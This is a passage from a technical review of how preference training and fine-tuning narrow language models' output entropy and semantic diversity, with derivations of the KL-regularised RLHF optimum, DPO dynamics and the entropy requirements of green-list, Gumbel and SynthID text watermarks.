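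A base model's longer replies to the same prompt usually had less entropy per token, but instruction tuning weakened or reversed this tendency in eleven of the twelve pairs. For Qwen in coding, the correlation between length and entropy per token went from −0.41 to 0.61. This is compatible with the decline that Yang and colleagues saw within replies, because they compared positions in a text rather than whole texts. The change modestly helps watermarking, since a long reply from an aligned model is less likely to consist of predictable filler.

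### Variety in wording and variety in meaning

All of these figures count choices of token, which can change the wording without changing the meaning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured variety in wording and in meaning separately in 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. They drew 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks, at a temperature of 0.6 for every model. To compare meanings, they used a second network to convert each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then averaged the distance between pairs of embeddings.

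The average distance was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for Think, which reasons at length before it answers, and 0.11 for Instruct, which answers directly. On average across tasks, Think kept 38% of the base model's semantic diversity and Instruct kept 34%. By another measure, 16 replies from the base model were equivalent to about 3.4 distinct ones, compared with about 1.8 for the final models.

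Karouzos and colleagues found that variety in wording did not fall along with variety in meaning. The number of distinct words and phrases, adjusted for length, stayed stable or rose after training. For Think's stories, this measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The rise does not prove that the aligned model had more choice at each step, because a base model that repeats itself also scores low on this measure. Yang and colleagues found no consistent relation between a similar measure and the branching factor.

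Much of the lost variety was wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues repeated the comparison using only correct replies, on six tasks where software can check the result. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of the narrowing came from removing errors. On mathematics, 57% to 64% of the loss remained, and on tests of whether models follow formatting instructions, 83% did.

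Embedding distance can miss differences that matter for uncertainty estimates. Two replies that name the mutations G12C and G12D would be almost identical by this measure, though only one can be right. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier to check whether one reply contradicts another. On questions about contested values, Think had lost 78% of its semantic diversity, but its replies still contradicted each other more than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. A two-thirds fall in embedding distance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that uncertainty about the answer fell by two thirds.

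Which training stage narrows outputs most depends on the recipe. In Think, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity, and the later stages barely changed the total. Its fine-tuning data came from only two other models. In Instruct, which drew on broader data, supervised fine-tuning removed 38 percentage points and DPO another 23. For the branching factor, Yang and colleagues found that in OLMo 2, an earlier generation, supervised fine-tuning had the larger effect at 7 billion parameters and DPO at 13 billion. The Olmo 3 versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of its semantic diversity on average. But they were much worse at the tasks, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

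To compare how much the topics of replies vary, G. and Lindsey gave the base and aligned versions of a model eight open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and drew 50 replies to each. On every prompt, the aligned version covered fewer topics, and its most common topic came up more often than the base version's did.

They argue that the aligned model's topic is fixed before it writes the first token. The counts alone can't show this, because they are also consistent with a topic that emerges as the model writes. So they forced replies to begin with a different topic, such as haggis. The aligned model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the same opening followed a prompt that asked about haggis. The base model showed the opposite effect.

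In a further test, G. and Lindsey let Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answer the open question freely, then replaced its stored internal record of that question with the record of a prompt about one particular topic. They had instructed the model to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. After the swap, it wrongly reported that someone had. This happened in all eight subject areas for at least some timings of the swap, which suggests that the model stores an intended topic as it reads the prompt.

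This early commitment would explain why the 50 replies vary so little, since they all share whatever the network has fixed by the end of the prompt. Their agreement also doesn't reflect confidence that the answer is correct, because the question of which food is interesting has no correct answer.

Cheng and colleagues tested how closely entropy per token tracks variety in meaning by fitting a statistical model to the embedding distances, adjusting for reply length, task and model family. At an average level of entropy, aligned models varied less in meaning than base models. But variety in meaning rose almost three times as steeply with entropy in aligned models. An increase of one standard deviation in entropy added 2.01 to the log-odds of the diversity score for aligned models and 0.69 for base models. Cheng and colleagues conclude that aligned models turn more of their remaining randomness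 into differences of meaning. Another possible explanation is that variety in meaning levels off as entropy rises. Because aligned models mostly have low entropy and base models high entropy, the slope would then be steeper for aligned models even if training had only lowered their entropy.

### Choices with known odds

For most prompts, nobody knows how much entropy a good model should have. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) used prompts containing numbers that determine the correct probabilities. One prompt describes a bag with 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, from which someone draws a marble without looking. The model should give the two colours almost equal probability, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave red 99.7%.

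Lovering and colleagues compared eight open base models with their chat versions. The chat versions' average entropy was lower by 0.50 bits on problems about colours, by 0.36 bits on similar problems in everyday settings, and by 1.19 bits on picking a whole number from a range where each number should be equally likely. The chat versions had about half the entropy that the stated odds required.

Here too the base models did not always do the task. On the colour problems they gave only 30% to 54% of their probability to the two colours and the rest to other ways of continuing the sentence, which makes their entropy hard to compare with a chat model's. On the number problems, however, they gave 82% to 96% to valid answers, so the base and chat versions were doing nearly the same task. Entropy still fell by more than half of the ideal 2.27 bits, which is too much to be explained by the base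 models not doing the task.

In these problems the lost entropy reflected real uncertainty about the outcome, not errors or variation in phrasing. A chat model that always picks red simulates a lottery poorly, and it will also appear certain about an outcome that is uncertain by design.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often reports a collapse of "policy entropy". *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) points out that researchers use this term for both the entropy of a whole reply and the average entropy per token, and that training software usually reports the per-token average. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, a search agent's average entropy per token fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

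Average entropy can fall during training even as entropy rises at some tokens. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) found that during the training of a model that reasons about images, average entropy declined while tokens with very high entropy, though still rare, became more common. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) followed Qwen3-14B through reinforcement learning and found that the tokens with the most entropy in the base model tended to gain the most, while those with little barely changed. It also found that more than 86% of the tokens in the top fifth by entropy were the same for the base model and the trained one.

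Final answers can still narrow. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) drew 256 replies per question from two small Qwen models before and after training and grouped them by final answer. Answer entropy fell at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the base model almost never got right. On hard questions, training often concentrated the replies on a wrong answer, which would damage an uncertainty estimate.

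*The Invisible Leash* (2025) measured token entropy and answer entropy on the same replies, using 32 replies per question and models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) cites it as evidence that the two can diverge. For one trained model, *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports that answers varied far more on one mathematics benchmark than on another (answer entropy of 4.88 versus 1.64), although individual tokens were slightly more predictable (token entropy of 0.065 versus 0.087).

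The amount of entropy lost also depends on the training settings. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies three that matter: the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, the number of updates made on samples from an older version of the model, and the diversity of the training problems. In runs where entropy collapsed more severely, the model's confidence also matched its accuracy less closely.

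### The size of the loss

Alignment training typically removes between 1 and 2.5 bits of entropy per token from ordinary chat models sampled at a temperature of 1. The first premise of the argument holds in that sense. But the size of the loss varies, and the remaining entropy varies even more. The aligned Gemma has about 0.06 bits per token when it writes code and 1.1 when it writes stories, so a 200-token reply would contain about 11 bits if it were code and 220 if it were a story.

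Alignment training less clearly reduces the other kinds of entropy. The total entropy of a whole reply can persist after training or even grow, as in Gemma's stories. Variety in meaning fell by about two thirds in the fully trained versions of Olmo 3, but hardly at all in the versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. On some tasks, most of the lost variety consisted of errors.

These comparisons don't include the strongest current models. The largest pairs of base and aligned models have 70 billion parameters, and G. and Lindsey say the models they compared are well behind the frontier. Outsiders can't compare closed models with their base versions, which are not public. Greater size alone is unlikely to prevent the narrowing, since *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger instruction-tuned models told less varied stories than smaller ones.

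## Why preference training concentrates probability

RLHF trains a model to earn a high reward while staying close to the starting model, and this trade-off can turn a mild preference into near-certainty. If 62% of raters prefer one answer to each of its two alternatives, the trained model may give that answer 99% of the time, even when the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. Researchers have also traced this concentration of probability to raters' preference for familiar text, to the way DPO moves probability, and to supervised fine-tuning.

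### Maximising reward with a penalty

For a given prompt, RLHF adjusts the model's probabilities π to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(y) is the reward for reply y, π₀ is the reference model (the model as it was before this stage), and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones:

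KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. To find the best π, define a distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. The new probability of a reply is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this as a Bayesian update, with the old model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence.

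Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. At β = 1, the formula multiplies 0.4 by e and each 0.3 by e^0.5, which gives 1.087, 0.495 and 0.495. Dividing by their sum gives the new probabilities. A weaker penalty, β = 0.1, has a far larger effect:

| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer (reward 1) | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
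| Second answer (reward 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.005 |
| Third answer (reward 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.005 |
| Shannon entropy, in bits | 1.57 | 1.47 | 0.09 |

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers a to b is 1/(1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). A reward gap of 0.5 then means that 62% of raters prefer the first answer. The ratio between any two answers shows how so small a majority can lead to 99%:

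π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

A reward gap of 0.5 between two responses multiplies the odds of the higher-reward one by 1.65 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out that at β = 0.001 the optimum is effectively a single solution. They conclude that the collapse comes from the objective itself, whichever training algorithm is used.

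Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring reply, or shares it among replies that tie for the highest score. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with the penalty, every reply the reference model could produce keeps some probability, and calls this avoiding mode collapse. In the example at β = 0.1, the second and third answers keep 0.5% each, but a set of ten samples would still contain only the first answer about 90% of the time.

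The formula can also raise entropy. If the reference model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the rarer one's reward is higher by 2.2β, the optimum is an even split, and entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1. Entropy falls when answers that are already likely get higher rewards, or when the differences in reward are large compared with β.

It also describes the end point of training, and developers can stop before reaching it. The Olmo 3 models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model had no KL penalty, yet they kept most of their semantic diversity. They still got many school mathematics problems wrong, so they were far from the maximum reward. The type of reward also mattered. Karouzos and colleagues found that the model trained to follow instructions kept 99% of the base model's semantic diversity, while the one trained to pass code tests kept 88%.

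When the reward is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the optimal model keeps correct answers in the same proportions to one another as in the reference model. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed. A network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in this case, a model that repeats one safe answer scores higher than a varied model that is occasionally wrong, because a small β gives almost no weight to staying close to the reference model. This is a qualitative prediction from the mathematics, not a measurement of how often it happens.

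### Preference collapse under a perfect reward

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model's answers should be as divided as the people it learned from, at least where the answers express preferences. If 51% of people prefer coffee and 49% tea, a model that maximises reward alone will always suggest coffee.

The KL penalty softens this but also biases the model towards the reference model's proportions. Suppose 70% of raters prefer tea, but the reference model suggests tea only 1% of the time and coffee otherwise. At β = 1, the optimal model suggests tea with probability 0.01 × 0.7 / (0.01 × 0.7 + 0.99 × 0.3), or about 2%. In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, a minority view practically disappears. A better reward model would not help, because the calculation already assumes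 a perfect one.

To see whether such lopsided starting points occur, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of replies from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model's relative probabilities for the two replies were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. This is limited evidence about opinions, because a long reply can be thousands of times less likely than a short one that expresses the same view, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is part of the cause. They did not measure the total probability of a view, which is the sum over all the ways of stating it.

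The collapse happens during reinforcement learning, but pretraining and supervised fine-tuning create the imbalance that it preserves.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

The raters themselves may favour predictable replies. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and connect it to psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to believe what is easy to read. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the base model finds easy to predict:

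r(y) = q(y) + α × ln π₀(y)

Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

Among replies of equal quality q, the exponent has the same effect as a lower sampling temperature, so the bias favours the replies that were already most likely.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more probable reply more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in log-probability raised a reply's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%. Replies that are equally correct can still differ in quality, so if the more probable replies were also clearer,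 part of this α reflects the raters' good judgement.

For one-word answers, the formula implies strong narrowing. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which would change the probabilities of three equally good answers from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.77, 0.11 and 0.11. The implied narrowing is much weaker for longer replies, because the estimate of α uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole reply. Among replies of 100 tokens, the same bias gives an exponent of only about 1.06. The measured α is therefore good evidence that the bias exists, but not that it explains most of the narrowing in essays or stories.

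*Verbalized Sampling* also reports a broader check on four preference datasets. Five base models gave the preferred reply the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, so human raters are not the only possible source of the pattern. The check did not control for correctness, and base models may simply assign higher probability to good replies.

Typicality bias enters during preference training, through the reward model in RLHF or directly through the preference pairs in DPO. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that collecting more data from similar raters would not remove the bias, because a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of it.

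### How DPO piles probability on the top tokens

DPO starts from the same optimum and works backwards. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) sets out the step: the optimum expresses each reward in terms of the model's own probabilities, and the unknown Z cancels when two replies to one prompt are compared. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, the loss is

−ln σ(β ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π₀(l)))

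where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). This loss keeps falling as the gap between the two terms grows, without limit. If the dataset holds one judgement per pair, the best fit treats the winner as certain to win, even if the next rater would have disagreed. Azar and colleagues warned in 2023 that DPO can therefore settle on deterministic outputs. As *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises their argument, a separately trained reward model provides regularisation that DPO lacks.

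The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies, so both can lose probability as long as the rejected one loses more. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews several analyses in which DPO often made even the preferred reply less likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a study of how single updates change a network, shows that most of the lost probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely, which it calls the squeezing effect.

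Preference training concentrates probability because of how the softmax works. Lowering one token's log-probability by a gradient step raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability, so the most likely of them gains most. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, and a step of size 1 lowers the last, the new probabilities are about 0.71, 0.21, 0.07 and 0.01. The second and third tokens have also become less likely, although the training example didn't involve them. The effect is stronger when the rejected output was already unlikely, which is common when the preference pairs come from another model. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument to whole replies and to reinforcement learning, which also lowers the probability of poor samples.

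Liu measured entropy per token at each stage of training Zephyr, an open chat model built on Mistral. It was 1.175 nats in the base model, 1.055 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO, so DPO removed more than twice as much entropy as supervised fine-tuning. The share of questions on which ten sampled answers all fell into one group rose from 0% to 1.5% and then to 4%. But for Tülu 3, which went through both DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the final share was only 0.5%. In Olmo 3 Think, DPO slightly raised semantic diversity on three mathematics and coding tasks. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning had already left so little difference between the preferred and rejected replies that DPO had little signal to train on.

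### Supervised fine-tuning on one answer per prompt

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model as much as preference training does, even though it involves no preferences. Its loss is the average surprisal of the example replies. If a prompt has only one example reply, the loss is lowest when the model gives that reply a probability of 1, even if many other replies would have been as good.

Training a model on one reply per prompt makes its output less varied when the replies resemble each other. If a thousand requests for a story were each paired with a very different story, the model would learn to vary. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's fine-tuning and preference data.

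*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* gives more systematic evidence. The better a fine-tuned model fitted held-out examples of its training data, the less varied its stories were, and adding more examples of the same kind reduced the variety further. This would also explain why larger fine-tuned models vary less, since they fit the data more closely. The paper distinguishes what a reply is about from how it is written. Developers mostly want fine-tuning to change the writing, but the loss also makes the model copy the narrow range of subjects in the training data.

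Olmo 3 provides a rough test of how training data affects diversity. Its Instruct version started from the narrowed Think model and went through a second round of supervised fine-tuning, on data from a broader set of models. In a typical task, this recovered 40% of the diversity that the first round had removed. The same training method therefore narrowed the outputs with one dataset and widened them with another. The new data also left out written-out reasoning, but that is unlikely to explain the recovery, because switching off the Think model's reasoning during use did not restore the diversity.

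### Noise, variety and doubt

A base model's outputs vary for at least three reasons. Some of the variation is noise, such as broken formatting or a reply that drifts to a different question. Some is variety among good answers, such as two haikus about the same trail. And some comes from uncertainty about which answer is true, as when a model names G12C as the target of sotorasib in some samples and G12D in others.

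The optimum depends only on each reply's old probability and its reward. The three answers from earlier, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, could be a clean reply and two garbled ones, three good haikus of which raters slightly prefer the first, or three dates for a treaty, with the first given in the most confident prose. If the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.5 in each case, the first answer always ends up with 99% of the probability at β = 0.1. The user gains a reliable format in the first case and loses two good haikus in the second. In the third, the user loses a sign that the model was unsure of the date, and the date that remains may be wrong.

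A more precise reward can remove only the noise. Korbak and colleagues describe a target distribution in which every text containing a curse word has zero probability and all other texts keep their original relative probabilities. This works only if the developer can specify the fault. When Xiao and colleagues instead rewarded entropy in general, without anchoring the model to a reference, the noise returned too. OPT-1.3B produced meaningless text, and its perplexity rose to more than 2,300, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF.

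A model can lose legitimate variety in its outputs while keeping the knowledge needed to produce it. When *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts that called for an even choice among options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option, although the models could describe the correct distribution in words. For some options the gap in logits was over 14 nats, or odds of more than a million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one. This collapse is not universal, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models varied more than the target distribution on some datasets.

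A model's samples can stop showing its uncertainty even when training rewards only correct answers. Suppose that, on many questions, the model's evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance. The model will be right 60% of the time if it always gives the first answer, but only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) if it samples in proportion to those chances. Rewarding correct answers therefore favours always giving the first, although the evidence is no stronger than before. Ten samples for each question will then all agree, even on the 40% of questions where the answer is wrong.

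### Narrowing as the purpose of training

Defenders of alignment training can argue that a model should concentrate on correct answers, and that overseers lose nothing when it stops making mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues cite Lake, Choi and Durrett for the view that the loss of diversity is only quality control, and their own results support it for some tasks. With one attempt at each school mathematics problem, the base model was right 56% of the time and Think 93%. With sixteen attempts, every model found the right answer at least once on 94% to 97% of the problems. Training mostly made the models more reliable on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points. Much of the disagreement among its answers was therefore error.

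For Think, the same vote added only 0.4 points. Voting corrects a mistake when most of the other samples are right, so the small gain suggests that this was rarely true of Think's remaining mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate than its single most probable answer, because the samples converged on the misconception. This happened to the base model too, so alignment training did not create the problem. But Think also had 79% less semantic diversity on those questions, which leaves fewer dissenting samples that could reveal the error. Korbak and colleagues raised this concern in 2022, noting that a full distribution over answers lets people measure a model's uncertainty, even when they only want the single best answer.

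This defence therefore fails for uncertainty estimates only where training replaces uncertainty with a consistent mistake. It does not apply to watermarking, which requires alternative wordings whether or not the text is correct.

The optimum makes bad replies rare without removing them. Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000 before training and a reward 1 point below that of the alternatives. At β = 0.1, its probability at the optimum is about 1 in 22 million. Users are much safer, but the reply is also harder to find in an audit. An auditor who draws 1,000 samples would have had a 63% chance of seeing it before training and will now almost certainly miss it.

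## How a text watermark uses entropy

If a model's entropy per token falls to a fifth of its original value, a watermark detector that uses a simple score needs about 25 times as much text. In theory, the best possible detector would need only about seven to ten times as much if entropy was already low. Watermarking schemes depend on different kinds of entropy, so the same fall in Shannon entropy can severely weaken one watermark and barely affect another.

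Dathathri and colleagues divide this kind of watermark into three parts. A seed generator combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce numbers that look random to anyone without the key. A sampling rule uses those numbers to choose the next token. Later, a scoring function recomputes the numbers from the text and the key and measures how closely the tokens follow them, so detection doesn't require the model or the prompt.

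### Green lists

In the green-list scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the previous token seeds a random number generator that splits the vocabulary into green and red tokens. The software then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token. This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, so δ = ln 2 doubles them.

The detector rebuilds the list at each position and counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a writer who knows nothing of the lists will use about γT green tokens. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds this:

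z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

A threshold of z = 4 wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

The stricter version bans red tokens. With half the vocabulary green, it needs only 16 tokens to reach that score, but it can forbid "Obama" after "Barack".

Kirchenbauer and colleagues prove a lower limit on the expected number of green tokens, using the average spike entropy S of the text:

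E[G] ≥ T × S × γe^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)γ)

With half the vocabulary green and δ = ln 2, the right-hand side is (2/3) × T × S, and the modulus in the spike entropy is 1/3. In a 200-token text where every token is certain, S is 0.75, the expected count is 100 and z is 0, as for unmarked text. If the model instead has four equally likely options at every step, S is 12/13, the expected count is at least 123, and z is at least about 3.3. Averaging over the number of options that happen to be green gives the true mean z, about 3.6.

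So even two bits of entropy per token would usually leave this text below the threshold of 4. Because z grows with the square root of the length, the guaranteed average reaches 4 at about 300 tokens. Raising the bias to δ = 2, which multiplies the odds by 7.4, would increase the average score for the same 200 tokens to 8.8 but distort the model's choices more.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested δ = 2 on OPT-1.3B, a small base model, with news articles as prompts. The average spike entropy was 0.807, for which the formula guarantees an average of at least 142 green tokens in 200. The actual average was 159.5, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. The texts it missed were all in the lowest quarter by spike entropy, and were typically passages that the model had memorised.

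### Aaronson's Gumbel scheme

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged but replaces the random draw. For each candidate token, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1. The software outputs the token with the largest value of R^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. An unlikely token has a large exponent, which pushes its value towards 0, so the software outputs it only if its R is very close to 1.

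Averaged over keys, the scheme chooses each token with probability exactly p, so it is distortion-free for a single output. It is named after Gumbel noise, a type of random noise, because adding this noise to each log-probability and taking the token with the highest total gives the same choice. With a fixed key, the same preceding tokens always lead to the same choice, which limits the variety of repeated replies.

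The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R), as *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) describes. In unmarked text, R is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each token scores 1 on average. Tokens that won because of a high R score more:

- A certain token wins whatever its R is, so it also scores 1 on average.
- A token with probability 1/2, chosen from two equal options, has the larger of two random numbers and scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5.
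- A token with probability 1/4, chosen from four equal options, has the largest of four and scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08.

These sums come from a standard fact about waiting times. For a random R, −ln(1 − R) behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts one year on average and whose chance of failing doesn't change with age. With four such bulbs, the first failure comes after a quarter of a year on average, the second a third of a year later, the third half a year after that, and the last after one more year. The largest of the four scores corresponds to the lifetime of the last bulb, so its average is the sum of these four waits.

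For probabilities between these values, the average lies on a smooth curve. A very unlikely token scores about ln(1/p) + 0.58, which is close to its surprisal in nats. The total score therefore tracks Shannon entropy. Aaronson stated a lower limit without publishing a proof, and *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) supplied one:

expected score ≥ n + (π²/6 − 1) × H

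Here n is the number of tokens and H is the expected sum of the Shannon entropies over all steps, in nats. The factor in brackets is about 0.645.

For 200 unmarked tokens, the total is about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. If the model chose among four equally likely tokens at every step, the watermark would raise the total to about 417, which is 15 standard deviations higher. The detector must account for length because longer texts have higher totals even without a watermark. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* found that a single threshold worked poorly for texts of different lengths. It instead converts the total into the probability that unmarked text of the same length would score lower.

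### SynthID's tournament

Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. In the version that Dathathri and colleagues describe, the software uses the key and the four preceding tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a random bit, called a g-value, for each of m layers. It then draws 2^m candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them up. Each layer is one round of the tournament. In each pair, the token with the higher g-value for that layer advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner becomes the next token.

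Thirty layers, the usual number in their experiments, would require about a billion candidates. Software can instead calculate the effect of each layer directly, using a formula that Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, write as

new p(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − q)

where q is the total probability of the tokens whose bit is 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each and only the first has a 1, the layer changes them to 0.75 and 0.25. Another key would favour the second token just as often, so on average the probabilities don't change.

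The detector averages the g-values over all tokens and layers. In unmarked text, each g-value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With 31 layers, the number of 1s for a token therefore follows the same distribution as the number of heads in 31 fair coin tosses (*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, 2026).

A match can favour a 1 only if the two candidates are different tokens. Two independent draws differ with probability 1 − Σp². When they do, the higher of two random bits is 1 three quarters of the time, instead of half. So the average g-value in the first layer is

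1/2 + (1 − Σp²)/4

A layer's average watermark score depends only on the chance that two draws pick the same token, which collision entropy measures. With four equally likely tokens, the average score is 0.6875. Over 200 tokens, a single layer would then score about 5.3 standard deviations above the unmarked average.

Each layer concentrates the probabilities, so later layers add less to the watermark signal. With two equally likely options, the average g-value is 0.625 in the first layer and 0.609 in the second. Dathathri and colleagues found that adding layers therefore eventually stops improving detection. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) proves that the same decline affects every distortion-free watermark built up in layers. It proposes making each layer weaker, which improved detection over many layers and resistance to edits.

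Feng and colleagues treat collision entropy as a limited resource that the layers use up. They divide 30 layers between two marks in the same text. One mark depends only on the previous token, so it survives most edits. The other depends on all the preceding text, so any visible change breaks it. A text with the first mark but not the second came from the model and was then altered. Every layer given to one mark leaves less entropy for the other, although the split is only roughly proportional. An aligned model with little entropy would have less to divide between the two marks.

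### The same entropy, three different signals

The three schemes respond differently to the lopsided choice from earlier, where one token has a 70% probability and thirteen share the other 30%. This choice has almost the same Shannon entropy as four equally likely options. The green-list column below assumes 200 tokens, half the vocabulary green and δ = ln 2.

| Choice at every step | Shannon entropy, in bits | Green list: guaranteed average z | Gumbel: average score per token | Tournament: average g-value in the first layer |
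|---|---|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Two equal options | 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.63 |
| Four equal options | 2 | 3.3 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| One at 70%, thirteen sharing 30% | 1.99 | 2.2 | 2.18 | 0.63 |

The lopsided choice gives the green list and the tournament only slightly more evidence than a choice between two equal options. It gives the Gumbel scheme slightly more evidence on average than a choice among four equal options, but that evidence is less even because most of it comes from the occasional unlikely token with a very high score.

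If training leaves the most likely token at 70% but moves the other 30% onto a single alternative, Shannon entropy falls from 1.99 bits to 0.88. The Gumbel scheme's average signal above the unmarked level falls by about 62%. The tournament's first-layer signal falls by only 17%, and the green list's guaranteed signal by 22%.

### How much text detection takes

In all three schemes, the score is a sum over tokens. The signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens n, while random variation grows with √n. If each token adds an average signal of c × h, where h is the entropy per token and c is a constant, the text stands out by k standard deviations when c × h × √n = k, so

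n = (k / (c × h))²

The required length therefore grows as 1/h². *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same growth for its own scheme. In the Gumbel scheme, c is at least 0.645, so the average signal reaches four standard deviations within about 38 tokens at an entropy of 1 nat per token, and within about 960 tokens at 0.2 nats. About half of texts at these lengths would score below that level, so reliable detection requires somewhat longer texts.

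The branching factors that Cheng and colleagues measured can be converted to entropy to estimate how much more text watermark detection would take after instruction tuning. Tuning cut Llama-3.1-8B's entropy for stories from 2.11 to 1.12 nats per token. By the 1/h² rule, detection would take about 3.5 times as much text. For code, entropy fell from 1.60 to 0.24 nats, so detection would take about 45 times as much. Many replies that contain code would be too short for the watermark to be detected.

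Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, asked how much of this cost is unavoidable. For a distortion-free watermark, they found that the smallest sufficient length grows as

n ∝ (1/h) × ln(1/h) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/β))

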